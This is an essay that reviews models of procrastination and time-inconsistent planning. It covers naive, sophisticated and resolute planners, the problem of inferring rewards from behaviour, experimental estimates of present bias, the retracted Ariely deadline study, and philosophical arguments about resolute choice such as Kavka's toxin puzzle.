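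*A Computational Model of Self-Signaling in Procrastination* argues that discounting models capture how impulsive procrastination is but do not easily explain which tasks people put off, why it feels bad and when they start. In its model, people infer their own competence from their progress. An observer whose prior contains only discounters can't find an explanation like this, however much data they have, and will report whichever discounter fits best.

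People also misjudge how long things take. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. An observer who assumes only that the student makes random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. To correct the inference, the observer must already know that people tend to underestimate how long tasks take.

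### Can behaviour alone separate values from mistakes?

All of these observers chose a short list of possible planners in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't drop the list and infer the planner from the data alone. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Their observer knows the person's full policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and looks for pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce it.

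Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy, because we can always define a planner that ignores the reward and follows that policy. Alice's walk is therefore compatible with her loving the café, hating it or caring about nothing. Watching her for longer won't help, since the observer already knows everything she would do. If the observer picks a reward function that fits and acts on it, they could lose at least half as much as in the worst case.

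Usually the answer to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. The simplest explanations turn out to be useless ones:

- The person would do all this whatever they valued, and they value nothing.
- The person always takes the act with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
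- The person always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

A sensible account of Alice, with her tastes and her weakness for donuts, takes longer to write down than any of these. If we reverse the sign of all her rewards and make her planner act against them, we get an account that is about as simple and predicts the same walk, but in which Alice wants to avoid the café and fails.

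Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planning that no observation could establish. They think people share such assumptions, because we often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The 2016 program has normative assumptions built in, since all of its planners try to get more of what they value and fail only through false beliefs, discounting or noise. The theorem shows that the program's conclusions about Alice come partly from the prior, not that they are wrong. I think comparing the program with human judges is more reasonable than it first looks, because Mindermann and Armstrong would look for the missing assumptions in shared human judgment.

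### What stays hidden even when the planner is known

Skalse and Abate give the observer much more help. The observer knows the planner's type, discount function and noise level, has unlimited data from a problem that ends within a fixed number of steps, and only has to recover the rewards.

Adding the same amount to the value of every act in a state doesn't change a softmax planner's choices there, because those choices depend only on the differences between the values. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated planners, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if the values they give to acts differ by an amount that depends only on the state. They also show that for any choice of these amounts, some reward function produces them. They give no exact description for resolute planners, whose choices can also depend on the time.

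This would be harmless if we only wanted to predict the same planner in the same problem. But we may want to know what the person would choose without their bias, and the hidden part matters for that. Here are two sets of rewards for the dinner example:

| State and act | Rewards A | Rewards B |
|---|---|---|
| start, short route | 0 | 0 |
| start, long route | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| shop door, buy a donut | 7 | 7 |
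| shop door, walk on | 0 | 6 |
| back street, walk on | 0 | 6 |
| café, eat | 12 | 0 |

Someone with rewards A wants the dinner, while someone with rewards B enjoys the walk and doesn't care about the dinner. For a sophisticated planner with k = 1, both sets of rewards make the short route worth 3.5 and the long route 3.75, and at the shop door both make the donut worth 7 and walking on worth 6. So the two people make the same choices at any noise level, if later selves choose without noise, as Skalse and Abate assume. Without discounting, the person with rewards A would walk past the donut shop and have dinner, for a total reward of 12, while the person with rewards B would stop for the donut, because 7 is more than 6.75. An assistant that saw only these choices wouldn't know which way to send the person to help them overcome their bias.

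Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment, any reward function can be replaced by another that leaves the observed planner's behaviour unchanged but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discounter gives the next step the same weight as the observed planner does, which for k = 1 means a discount factor of 0.5.

The example also shows that the observer may not be able to identify the planner's type. A naive planner with rewards B has the same values at the start and at the shop door as a sophisticated planner with rewards A, so both take the long route. The naive planner takes it because it likes that walk, not to avoid temptation. The 2016 program excludes this explanation because it assigns rewards to restaurants and not to particular streets.

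### Finding the discount factors

Economists face the same problem when they estimate present bias from records of what people did. Abbring and colleagues, in a paper that dates from 2020 and became public in 2025, first show that any values of β and δ can explain any set of choice probabilities. If we fix the utility of one act at zero, exactly one set of utilities for the other acts makes a sophisticated planner choose with those probabilities. So without further assumptions, economists can't tell from the data whether people are present-biased.

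The extra assumption, called an exclusion restriction, is that an act is known to have the same immediate utility in two situations that lead to different futures. For example, suppose the café serves a better dinner on Fridays, while the donuts and the walk are the same every day. If the person buys fewer donuts on Fridays, only the prospect of the dinner can explain the change, so we can infer from its size how much weight the person gives to a reward one step away.

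Two such restrictions give the observer two equations for β and δ. Abbring and colleagues prove that these have a finite number of solutions. The maximum number depends on how many periods the problem has or, if it has no last period, on how many states. Each solution comes with its own set of utilities, so the observer may still have several candidates.

In practice, the data give a good estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately. A reward one step away gets weight βδ, so β = 0.8 with δ = 0.95 and β = 0.76 with δ = 1 both give it 0.76. Two steps away, the weights are 0.72 and 0.76, which are hard to tell apart in a sample of ordinary size. Abbring and colleagues found the same difficulty in simulations of a three-period problem, even though its equations have a single solution. They suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who give up later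 options for no immediate benefit.

Their method also assumes that people are sophisticated, and it does not easily extend to people who are naive or partly naive. An earlier study of women's decisions about mammograms, by Hanming Fang and Yang Wang, allowed for partial naivety, but Abbring and Daljord later showed that its proof of identification was wrong.

### Freeman's test

To tell naive people from sophisticated ones, it helps to change the options and see what happens. Freeman asks when a person would do a one-off task if they had various sets of opportunities, and compares the answers. Take the person with one cinema ticket, β = 1/2, and films worth 5, 8 and 13 on successive Saturdays. The table shows which film each person sees if the cinema opens only on some of these days:

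| Films on offer | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 and 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 5, 8 and 13 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Adding the film worth 13 to the first row makes the naive person go a week later, although they never see that film. Adding the film worth 8 to the second row makes the sophisticated person go two weeks earlier, although they don't see that one either. Someone with consistent preferences would make neither change, because adding an option they wouldn't choose doesn't affect their choice. By the theorem mentioned earlier, only a naive person can make the first change and only a sophisticated person the second, so an observer who sees either change can tell which type the person is.

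The observer needs only the dates, and doesn't have to know how much the person likes the films or assume a particular discount function. Freeman gives the example of a professor who moves a deadline from the start of the exam period to the end. A naive student may start later because of the extra time, but a sophisticated student may finish earlier than they would have under the old deadline, because they realise they would otherwise end up doing the work just before an important exam.

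An observer can also vary the films to learn how much a partly aware person knows about their bias. Behaviour switches from sophisticated to naive at a believed β of 0.615 when the middle film is worth 8, and at 7/13, or 0.538, when it is worth 7. A person who goes on the first Saturday when the middle film is worth 8, but waits when it is worth 7, must therefore believe that their β is between 0.538 and 0.615.

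The test needs the same person, or very similar people, to face two sets of options that differ only by one added option. For example, extending a deadline would spoil the comparison if it also suggested that the assignment is harder than expected. The test also needs a task that people do once. Freeman cites a result by Laura Blow and coauthors that data on spending and saving can't distinguish a naive present-biased person from a time-consistent one.

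## Do people plan like naive or sophisticated agents?

Freeman's test uses only the dates on which people act. An experimenter can also ask people what they expect to do and then check whether they do it. A sophisticated planner would act as predicted, but a naive one often wouldn't.

### Predicting one's own work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 people over seven weeks. Participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do, at various wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose to do when the time came.

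Because pay always came after the work, someone deciding about next week multiplies both by β, which cancels out, but someone deciding about today multiplies only the pay by β. Suppose the effort of a task counts as 10 against doing it and the wage counts as 11 in favor. A person with β = 0.83 agrees to do the task next week but refuses to do it now, because 0.83 × 11 is 9.13, which is less than 10.

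Participants chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, and Augenblick and Rabin estimated β at 0.83. They also estimated that participants understood no more than 24 per cent of this bias, which means participants believed their β was about 0.96 or higher, close to full naivety. Someone with a β of 0.83 who believed it was 0.96 would keep putting off a job until tomorrow if each day of delay raised the effort required by between about 4 and 20 per cent.

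Cerrone et al. (2026) found that people were more aware of their own bias. They point out that Augenblick and Rabin had to assume that people are equally biased about effort and money, and equally aware of both biases. To avoid this assumption, they ran a three-day online study and paid everyone on the third day, so pay was immediate for some choices and delayed for others. The 80 participants in their analysis chose 14 per cent more tasks for a later day than for the same day. In the main estimate, β was 0.70 for effort and 0.95 for money, and participants believed their β for effort was 0.80.

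On these figures, people foresee about two-thirds of their bias. But the sample is small, and 0.80 is not significantly different from either 0.70 (full sophistication) or 1 (full naivety). The participants also had to predict only a day or two ahead, which may be easier than predicting a week ahead.

Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. If an accurate prediction earns a large reward, a sophisticated person can predict that they will work hard and so give their later self a reason to do it. Cerrone et al. therefore offered only 20 pence for accuracy on one prediction picked at random.

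People may expect present bias in others but not in themselves. Cerrone et al. cite an experiment by Fedyk in which participants had a β of 0.82 to 0.86. They estimated other people's β at 0.87, which is about right, but their own at 1.03 to 1.05.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) models a person who can find out how much self-control they have by spending time on it. In one example, a school leaver should go to university if she can rely on her future patience and start an apprenticeship if she can't. She thinks she will probably be patient but isn't sure, so she plans to start university next year. She neither begins the apprenticeship nor stops to find out, and a year later she may do the same again. This can happen to a hyperbolic discounter even when finding out takes only time, but to a beta-delta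 discounter only when it also takes effort or money.

The evidence of present bias is much stronger for work than for money. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) tested both and found very little time inconsistency in choices about money. According to Cerrone et al., the study's estimates of β were 0.89 for effort and 0.99 for money. One likely reason is that people don't have to spend money on the day they get it, whereas they feel effort immediately.

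Even the estimates for effort may understate present bias. Experimenters often ask for many choices and then carry out one at random, as Cerrone et al. did, so no single choice is certain to be carried out. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days in advance and again when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to be carried out.

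### Choosing one's own deadlines

The other sign of sophistication is a wish to restrict one's later choices. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence was a 2002 paper by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In its second study, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents, each containing 100 mistakes. Those with evenly spaced deadlines supposedly corrected 136 mistakes on average, and those with a single deadline at the end 71. Students who set their own deadlines fell in between. The usual conclusion was that people know they procrastinate and can help themselves by setting deadlines, but that evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else work better.

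The data behind this conclusion turned out to be unreliable. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined a file that Kyle Hyndman had received from Ariely's email address in 2006. Of the 20 students with a single deadline, 18 matched another student's score exactly on each of the three documents. Doing well on one document barely predicted doing well on the next. They concluded that the data "were severely tampered with or fabricated". Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, accepted this and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely said the data could not be trusted and he wasn't sure how this had happened. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026).

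Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. Of those who could set their own deadlines, 93 per cent set a binding one for each of the first two documents, and 89 per cent did so for the third. On average, these deadlines fell about 12, 8 and 4 days before the end. But neither self-set nor evenly spaced deadlines made a detectable difference to the number of mistakes found, the days of lateness or the pay. Many people dropped out, and even the group with evenly spaced deadlines, which submitted the most, handed in only 52 per cent of its documents.

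Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect the very large effects in the original paper, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Two earlier experiments suggest that deadlines can do harm. In one, by Burger and colleagues, people earned 95 dollars if they studied for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded with no intermediate deadlines, but only about 40 per cent did when they also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, by Bisin and Hyndman, people with deadlines worked until close to the last moment, misjudged how hard the task was and ran out of time.

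In his response, Wertenbroch separates the demand for commitment, which he considers fairly robust, from the effect of commitment on performance. Two of the field studies he lists found both. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin offered clients of a Philippine bank a savings account that paid no extra interest and that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. About 28 per cent accepted, and over a year the savings of everyone offered the account grew by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group. Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers an account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, about a quarter of them passed because of it.

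Take-up therefore depends heavily on what the device costs. A free deadline with a small fine appeals to anyone who thinks their β is even slightly below 1, so the 93 per cent is compatible with the near-naivety that Augenblick and Rabin found. People need a stronger belief in their own bias to put savings at risk. Demand for commitment is also an imperfect sign of self-knowledge. Cerrone et al. cite an experiment by Carrera and colleagues in which making people more aware of their bias reduced their demand for commitment.

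### Mistakes that look like impatience

All of this assumes that the discount function describes what people want. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, tested whether the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money comes from the difficulty of the calculation. They asked people to value delayed payments, such as 50 dollars in 12 months, and immediate payments that would first shrink, such as 50 dollars reduced 12 times by 4 per cent. The second kind involves no waiting, so impatience can't affect the answer. The correct value in that example is 50 × 0.96^12, or about 30.60 dollars.

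People's answers were about equally hyperbolic in both cases. For the questions without any delay, a standard estimate of β was 0.85, which most economists would have taken as strong evidence of present bias. People who made larger errors on these questions also discounted delayed payments more hyperbolically (correlation 0.34). Answers were more hyperbolic among people who were unsure of them or changed them when asked again. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85 per cent of the decline in impatience over longer delays to such errors.

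An example shows how errors can produce a hyperbola. Suppose someone can't do the sum and answers halfway between the correct amount and a vague guess of 35 dollars. After one reduction the correct amount is 48, so they say 41.50, as if the money had shrunk by 17 per cent. After 24 reductions the correct amount is 18.77, so they say 26.88, as if it had shrunk by about 2.6 per cent a step. Because their answers don't change enough with the number of steps, they look impatient about the near future and patient about the distant one.

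Some present bias survives this test. If both payments move further into the future by the same delay, people become more patient, as in the choice between juice now and juice in five minutes. Enke and colleagues found this effect with real delays but not in the questions without delay, and it was no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers. So a k that a modeller fits to a whole curve of money choices probably measures arithmetic more than temptation, while a comparison that only moves both dates is a safer test of present bias. (It still leaves open Halevy's question of whether the same people would reverse their choice later.)

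### A patient agent with poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, start from an agent that doesn't discount at all. It has to estimate how good each future event will be by imagining it, and its imagination is less accurate the further away the event is. An event at delay t has a true value u, and the agent's simulation returns u plus random noise with variance σ²t. Before simulating anything, the agent knows that events of this kind have values with mean 0 and variance v. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate is the simulated value multiplied by

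v/(v + σ²t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/v.

This is the hyperbolic function from the first section, with α in place of k. The agent has no preference for the present, but it shrinks its estimate towards 0 because it treats its simulation of distant events as unreliable.

With α = 1, this agent walks into the donut shop like a naive planner. It starts on the short route because it is shorter and leaves both meals available. At the shop door, it knows that the donut is worth exactly 7. The dinner is worth 12, but because it is still a step away, the agent estimates its value at 6 on average and buys the donut more often than not. The agent would never pay to have the shop closed, because it expects to know more at the door and wants to be able to use that knowledge.

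Gabaix and Laibson expect such an agent to discount less if it has more experience, more time to think or more at stake. They cite monkeys that appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second in an abstract task on a screen but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled foraging. They also link poor foresight to projection bias, the tendency to judge future experiences by present ones. Augenblick and Rabin found this bias in participants who wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks if they chose just after working instead of just before.

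### Good reasons to give up

A person may also abandon a plan to wait because of what they learn while waiting. Suppose someone is on hold about a refund worth 10. Each minute on hold is worth −0.1 to them, and they could hang up at any time and do something else worth 5. Three times in four, a representative answers after one minute, and otherwise after an hour. At first, holding is the better choice. After a minute without an answer, they know that another 59 minutes remain, so holding is worth only 10 − 5.9 = 4.1, and they hang up. Holding for a minute and hanging up if nobody answered was the best plan from the start, even though it looks like a loss of willpower.

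Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable argued in 2013 that many apparent failures to delay gratification are of this kind, because people often don't know how long a reward will take. In an experiment they published in 2012, people who had experienced waits that were usually short but sometimes very long gave up sooner than people whose waits had a fixed upper limit. Uncertainty can also cause real mistakes. *The Timing of Suboptimality* reports that people came close to the best strategy when they knew how much time they had, but when the deadline was uncertain, they spent too long on immediately rewarding tasks and then tried to catch up too late.

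Impatience could also vary. In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026), a borrower draws a new discount factor at random each period and may overestimate the chance of drawing a patient one. In the dinner example, this person buys the donut if the factor drawn at the shop door is below 7/12. Their preferences are time-consistent because they agree from the start that buying it would be right if they turned out to be that impatient, though they think this unlikely. If they are certain of being patient later but always draw the impatient value, they behave exactly like a fully naive beta-delta agent.

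The two accounts differ about what is good for the borrower. Economists who assume present bias usually judge outcomes by long-run utility, and so find that people consume too early. Chatterjee and Garrett treat the impatient draws as the person's real preferences and find that credit contracts often make people consume too late.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Leaving work until late doesn't by itself show that someone plans naively. Chebolu and Dayan studied 173 students who had a 16-week semester to complete seven hours of research participation. In their simulations, if credit arrives only at the end of the semester, an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 a week leaves the work until then and never changes its plan. A student who discounts effort more steeply than reward (factors of 0.5 and 0.9) also finishes at the end, but first plans to start in week 2, and in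 week 2 plans to start in week 4. An observer would have to ask the students about their plans to tell the two apart.

| Explanation | Pays to remove a later option? | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive planner | No | Predicts too much work, even on a familiar task |
| Sophisticated planner | Yes, if the temptation is strong enough | Predicts its own lapses |
| Calculation errors | No | Same pattern when there is no delay |
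| Poor foresight | No | Pattern fades with experience or time to think |
| Uncertain waiting time | No | Keeps waiting once it knows how long the wait will be |
| Varying discount factor, correct beliefs | No | Gives in as often as it said it would |

Participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment mispredicted their own choices, which is evidence against both the sophisticated planner and a varying discount factor with correct beliefs. An uncertain waiting time can't explain the errors either, because participants chose tasks for known dates. The remaining explanations are the naive planner and poor foresight. An experimenter could distinguish them by checking whether the gap between predictions and choices closes as people get used to the task.

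Neither a fully naive planner nor a patient one with poor foresight has any reason to set binding deadlines, so the binding deadlines in the replication are evidence against both. A planner with a true β of 0.83 that believes it is 0.96 fits both results, though the evidence comes from different people doing different work. A stricter test would ask the same people to predict their work and to name a price for a binding deadline, because people who underestimate their bias should also offer too little for the deadline.

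## Should a planner predict its later choice or hold to its earlier plan?

Underestimating one's own bias is a factual mistake, and nobody defends it. But a planner that predicts its later choices correctly must still decide whether to plan around them, as the sophisticated planner does, or to make the best plan and hold to it, as the resolute planner does. Economists have mostly thought that only the sophisticated planner is rational, while several philosophers have defended the resolute one.

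### Strotz and the potential addict

Strotz thought it rational to drop yesterday's plan because "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function". Someone who foresees this can bind themselves in advance or, failing that, choose the best plan that they will carry out. Strotz treated a person's future disobedience as a constraint on the available plans, much like a budget. He thought binding was the better strategy where it was possible, but that it was rare because of risk: people who don't know what they will want or be able to do later will give something up to keep their options open. He doesn't recommend holding to a plan by resolve alone.

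Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through a 1976 example from the economist Peter Hammond for each kind of planner. A person can take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, take it and become an addict, or never start. Beforehand, they most want to take it and then stop, and least want to become an addict. Once they have started, they prefer continuing to stopping.

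The naive planner starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated planner never starts. The resolute planner starts and then stops, the best outcome by its original ranking. Few of us would advise anyone to try this, because an addict may be unable to stop. The dispute is about temptations that a person can resist, such as a donut.

### Three conditions that conflict

McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argued that several plausible conditions on choice over time can conflict, and that theories of rational choice have to weaken some of them. Three of these conditions matter here:

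- *Judging plans by their outcomes.* The planner ranks plans only by what would happen if it carried them out. It makes no difference whether it settles everything in one choice or in several.
- *Dynamic consistency.* At each later point, the planner does what its plan specifies, unless it has learned something new or makes a slip.
- *Separability.* At each later point, the planner chooses as it would if it had started there. The path that led there is irrelevant, and so is any plan it made on the way.

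In the dinner example, no planner can meet all three. At the start, the plan with the best outcome is to take the short route and walk on to the café, which is worth 4. Dynamic consistency then requires the planner to walk on at the shop door. But a planner that began its evening there would compare 7 with 6 and buy the donut, so separability requires the original planner to buy it too.

The naive planner gives up dynamic consistency, since it plans to walk past the shop and then goes in. The resolute planner gives up separability, since it walks past a shop that it would have entered if it had started there. The sophisticated planner keeps both conditions but no longer judges plans by their outcomes alone. It rejects the plan with the best outcome because it predicts that it wouldn't follow through.

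A defender of sophistication could answer, following Strotz, that the planner still judges by outcomes but has fewer plans to choose from. To test this, suppose a free taxi will drive the planner along either route and make the stops it orders at the start, but won't accept changes. The sophisticated planner orders the short route to the café, for a value of 4. On foot, where it can physically reach the same three outcomes, it takes the long route, for a value of 3.75. So its choice depends on how the decisions are spread over time as well as on the outcomes.

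### Hammond's position

Hammond thinks that a rational agent wouldn't have this problem. His *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1991) restates axioms he published in 1988. They concern rules that specify which acts are acceptable at every decision point of a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance determines an outcome.

The rule must cover every finite tree. It must also recommend the same acts at a given point whether we consider the whole tree or only the part still ahead. Hammond calls this consistency, but it's closer to McClennen's separability, because it requires ignoring the past, not keeping to plans. He considers it almost a tautology, because someone who reaches a decision point faces only what comes after it, so a different recommendation made earlier "really carries no force". Finally, if the same consequences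 are achievable in two trees, the rule must lead to the same consequences in both, which he calls consequentialism.

Hammond proves from these axioms that the agent must behave as if it had a single complete ranking of consequences. None of our three planners behaves this way. Given a taxi at the start, each picks the dinner over the donut, but if it begins at the shop door, it picks the donut over the dinner, although the two options are the same. The theorem therefore counts against the preferences that create the problem and doesn't favour sophisticated over resolute planning.

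Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) gives plans even less weight than his earlier work does. The agent makes a new plan at every decision point and carries out only its next move. These plans are typically inconsistent, but Hammond calls this "really irrelevant" because the agent's actual behaviour is consistent by construction.

The naive planner fits this description. It sets out for the café, makes a new plan at the shop door and counts as consistent throughout. Hammond would criticise it for a different reason. He requires an agent to act as if it were avoiding consequences it could have predicted it would regret. He takes the idea from the statistician Leonard Savage, who described a man tempted to add a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio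 if he already owned the car. The naive planner makes a similar mistake, since whether it chooses the donut or the dinner depends on when it has to choose.

Hammond and McClennen disagreed mainly about risk. In one example, people have an 11 per cent chance of being offered a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million ten times in eleven and otherwise nothing. If they get nothing in the other 89 per cent of cases, most people would plan to gamble, since they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If they get $1 million in those other cases, most would plan to take the certain million, because they then can't end up with nothing. But once the offer is made, the other cases are no longer possible, so separability requires the same choice in both versions, and someone with these preferences will have to abandon one of the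 two plans.

Hammond's axioms rule out these preferences, but McClennen defended people who have them and hold to both plans. In *Connections*, a later chapter of the book, he describes his aim as a "pragmatically defensible solution" for agents who don't fit expected utility theory. His argument has to be adapted to apply to an impatient planner, whose ranking changes without any chance event.

### Is sophistication wasteful?

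The most direct argument for resolute choice is that all the planner's selves can agree on it. The table shows what each of the three planners gets in the dinner and gym examples, as valued by the self at step 0, which makes the plan, and by the self at step 1, when the tempting option would be available.

| Example | Planner | What happens | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner | Naive | short route, donut | 3.5 | 7 |
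| Dinner | Sophisticated | long route, dinner | 3.75 | 6 |
| Dinner | Resolute | short route, dinner | 4 | 6 |
| Gym | Naive | buys, goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Gym | Sophisticated | doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Gym | Resolute | buys, exercises | 1 | −1 |

In the dinner example, resolute choice weakly dominates sophisticated choice because it is better for one self and worse for none. The self at step 0 gains 0.25 by getting the same dinner without the detour. The self at step 1 does equally well under either choice, since it is one step from the dinner in both cases.

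Resolute choice doesn't dominate the naive outcome, because it isn't better for every one of the planner's selves. The self at the shop door gets 7 from the donut and would get only 6 from walking on.

The alarm clock is a similar case, because the sophisticated planner gives up 0.1 to make itself get up when it could have done so by holding to its earlier plan.

In the gym example, though, the sophisticated planner gives up the benefit. If it were resolute, the self at step 0 would gain 1 and the self at step 1 would lose 1, so neither outcome dominates the other. Only the naive outcome is wasteful here, because the planner pays for a membership it never uses and no self gains. The sophisticated planner's outcome matches O'Donoghue and Rabin's result that only immediate rewards can lead sophisticated people to choices that all their selves would want to improve on. Their theorem doesn't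 cover the alarm clock, where the unpleasant part is immediate but the planner can pay for a commitment device.

The dominance argument also requires us to know how the tempted self ranks options that are no longer open. In Hammond's drug example, we know that the addict prefers carrying on to stopping, but not whether they would rather never have started, so we can't say whether the sophisticated planner's caution was wasteful.

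Even in the dinner example, the argument leaves unclear why the self at the shop door should choose a dinner worth 6 over a donut worth 7. The earlier self has already avoided the detour, and nothing that happens now can bring it back, so the choice is no longer between a short and a long route to the same dinner.

### The toxin puzzle

In 1983, Gregory Kavka described a case where the later self has even less reason to comply. Chrisoula Andreou discusses it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025). A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight tonight you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon, you will receive a million dollars tomorrow morning. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours earlier. You may not set up a penalty for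 failing to drink or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

Most people would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you can see this tonight, you know you won't drink. It seems impossible to intend to do something you are sure you won't do, so you don't get the money.

This puzzle arises even without impatience or a change in preferences. Suppose the money is worth 100 and the illness −1, with no discounting. The outcomes then have the same values at midnight and in the afternoon. Having the money without drinking is worth 100, having the money and drinking is worth 99, and having neither is worth 0. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that it won't drink, so it doesn't get the money and ends up with 0.

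The resolute planner program, which keeps its initial discount weights, would not drink the toxin either. By the afternoon, only the illness lies ahead, and it counts against drinking whatever the weights are. Keeping the original weights and keeping the plan lead to the same act in the dinner example but not in the toxin puzzle, so a planner can win the million there only if it treats having adopted the plan as a reason to carry it out.

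### Judging the procedure instead of the act

David Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person drinks the toxin. They argue that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves your concerns. People who are willing to stick to a plan they did well to adopt get the million, while people who choose the act that best serves their concerns at every point don't. So the better way of deliberating involves some resolve, and it requires drinking the toxin because the plan to drink it was a good one to adopt.

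The same reasoning applies to the self at the shop door. A planner that buys donuts at shop doors, and knows this about itself, would have taken the long route and would not be at the door. Only a planner that mispredicts its own choice can get the 7. A planner that predicts correctly gets (4, 6) if it would walk past the shop and (3.75, 6) if it would buy a donut.

This argument depends on what counts as having done well to adopt a plan, and for which self. In the toxin puzzle, the person who has to drink still ends up with 99, instead of the 0 they would have had if they couldn't form the intention. In the dinner example, the self at the door does exactly as well as under sophisticated planning. In the gym example, the self that has to exercise does worse. The argument is therefore strongest in the toxin puzzle, which is also where its conclusion is hardest to believe. Andreou reports that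 philosophers disagree about whether drinking could be rational, and those who find the idea absurd see it as an objection to Gauthier and McClennen.

The opposing view is that a good procedure can lead to bad acts. Derek Parfit described a man, whom Andreou calls Moe, facing a robber who threatens to shoot his children unless he opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill them all even if he complies. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and begs the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber does best to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but that doesn't make Moe's ravings rational. On this view, it could likewise be rational to become someone who will drink the toxin, even though drinking it would be irrational.

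### Plans and later regret

Michael Bratman defends a more limited kind of resolve. He argues that people are planning creatures, and that plans can help us reach complex goals only if we take them seriously. He thinks this means that there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and that we should consider how we will see matters when the plan is complete or at suitable stages along the way.

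The general pressure to stick to a plan already helps when a later self is indifferent between its options, as the self at the shop door is if the dinner is worth exactly 14. Without this pressure, the planner's route depends on what that self happens to do. With Bratman's pressure, that self walks on because that was the plan, so the planner can safely take the short route. The pressure would also help in the task without a deadline. Suppose the person plans to do the task at step 1, and otherwise at step 4, step 7 and so on. At step 1, doing the task feels like a cost of 1 and waiting for step 4 feels like a cost of 1.1, so the person prefers to keep to the plan. The person goes wrong only by reopening the question and expecting to do the task at step 2. Bratman's pressure rules out reopening the question without requiring any self to act against its preferences.

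Andreou discusses a harder case by John Broome, based on the story of Abraham. Abraham might find that obeying God and saving his son are so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. He can then reasonably set out to sacrifice Isaac, and reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But these two choices together lead to a worse outcome than never setting out, because he has already damaged his son's trust in him. Someone who sticks to their plan avoids this outcome, whichever plan they chose.

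For real temptation, Bratman relies on regret. Other things being equal, a rational planner doesn't change a plan in a way that it will later regret. At the gym, the self at step 1 would rather go home, but if it does, it will regret one step later that it missed a benefit worth 30. Bratman's principle therefore supports exercising, which the dominance argument couldn't do.

Bratman's regret test gives a different answer to the toxin puzzle. If you have the million and haven't drunk the toxin, you won't later wish you had drunk it. So the test gives you no reason to drink, which fits most people's judgement. But if you know this beforehand, you can't form the intention to drink, so you don't win the money.

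One difficulty with using regret is that it depends on how people value the past. Once the evening is over, a person who counts past pleasures in full would rather have had a dinner worth 12 than a donut worth 7, but a person who cares only about the future has nothing to regret. Andreou suggests that, when it comes to pain, most people lean toward caring only about the future. In her variation on a thought experiment of Parfit's, they would rather have had a terribly painful ten-hour procedure yesterday than have a nine-hour one tomorrow.

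The other difficulty is that regret can count against a plan the planner never wanted to change. Suppose the dinner is worth only 9. The planner prefers the donut at the start, by 3.5 to 3, and at the shop door, by 7 to 4.5, so it plans to buy the donut and does. Looking back without discounting, it would rather have had the dinner. Bratman's condition doesn't rule this out, since it applies only to changing a plan. But if future regret is a reason to walk past the shop when the dinner is worth 12, it's hard to see why it isn't one when the dinner is worth 9.

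### Temptation in small steps

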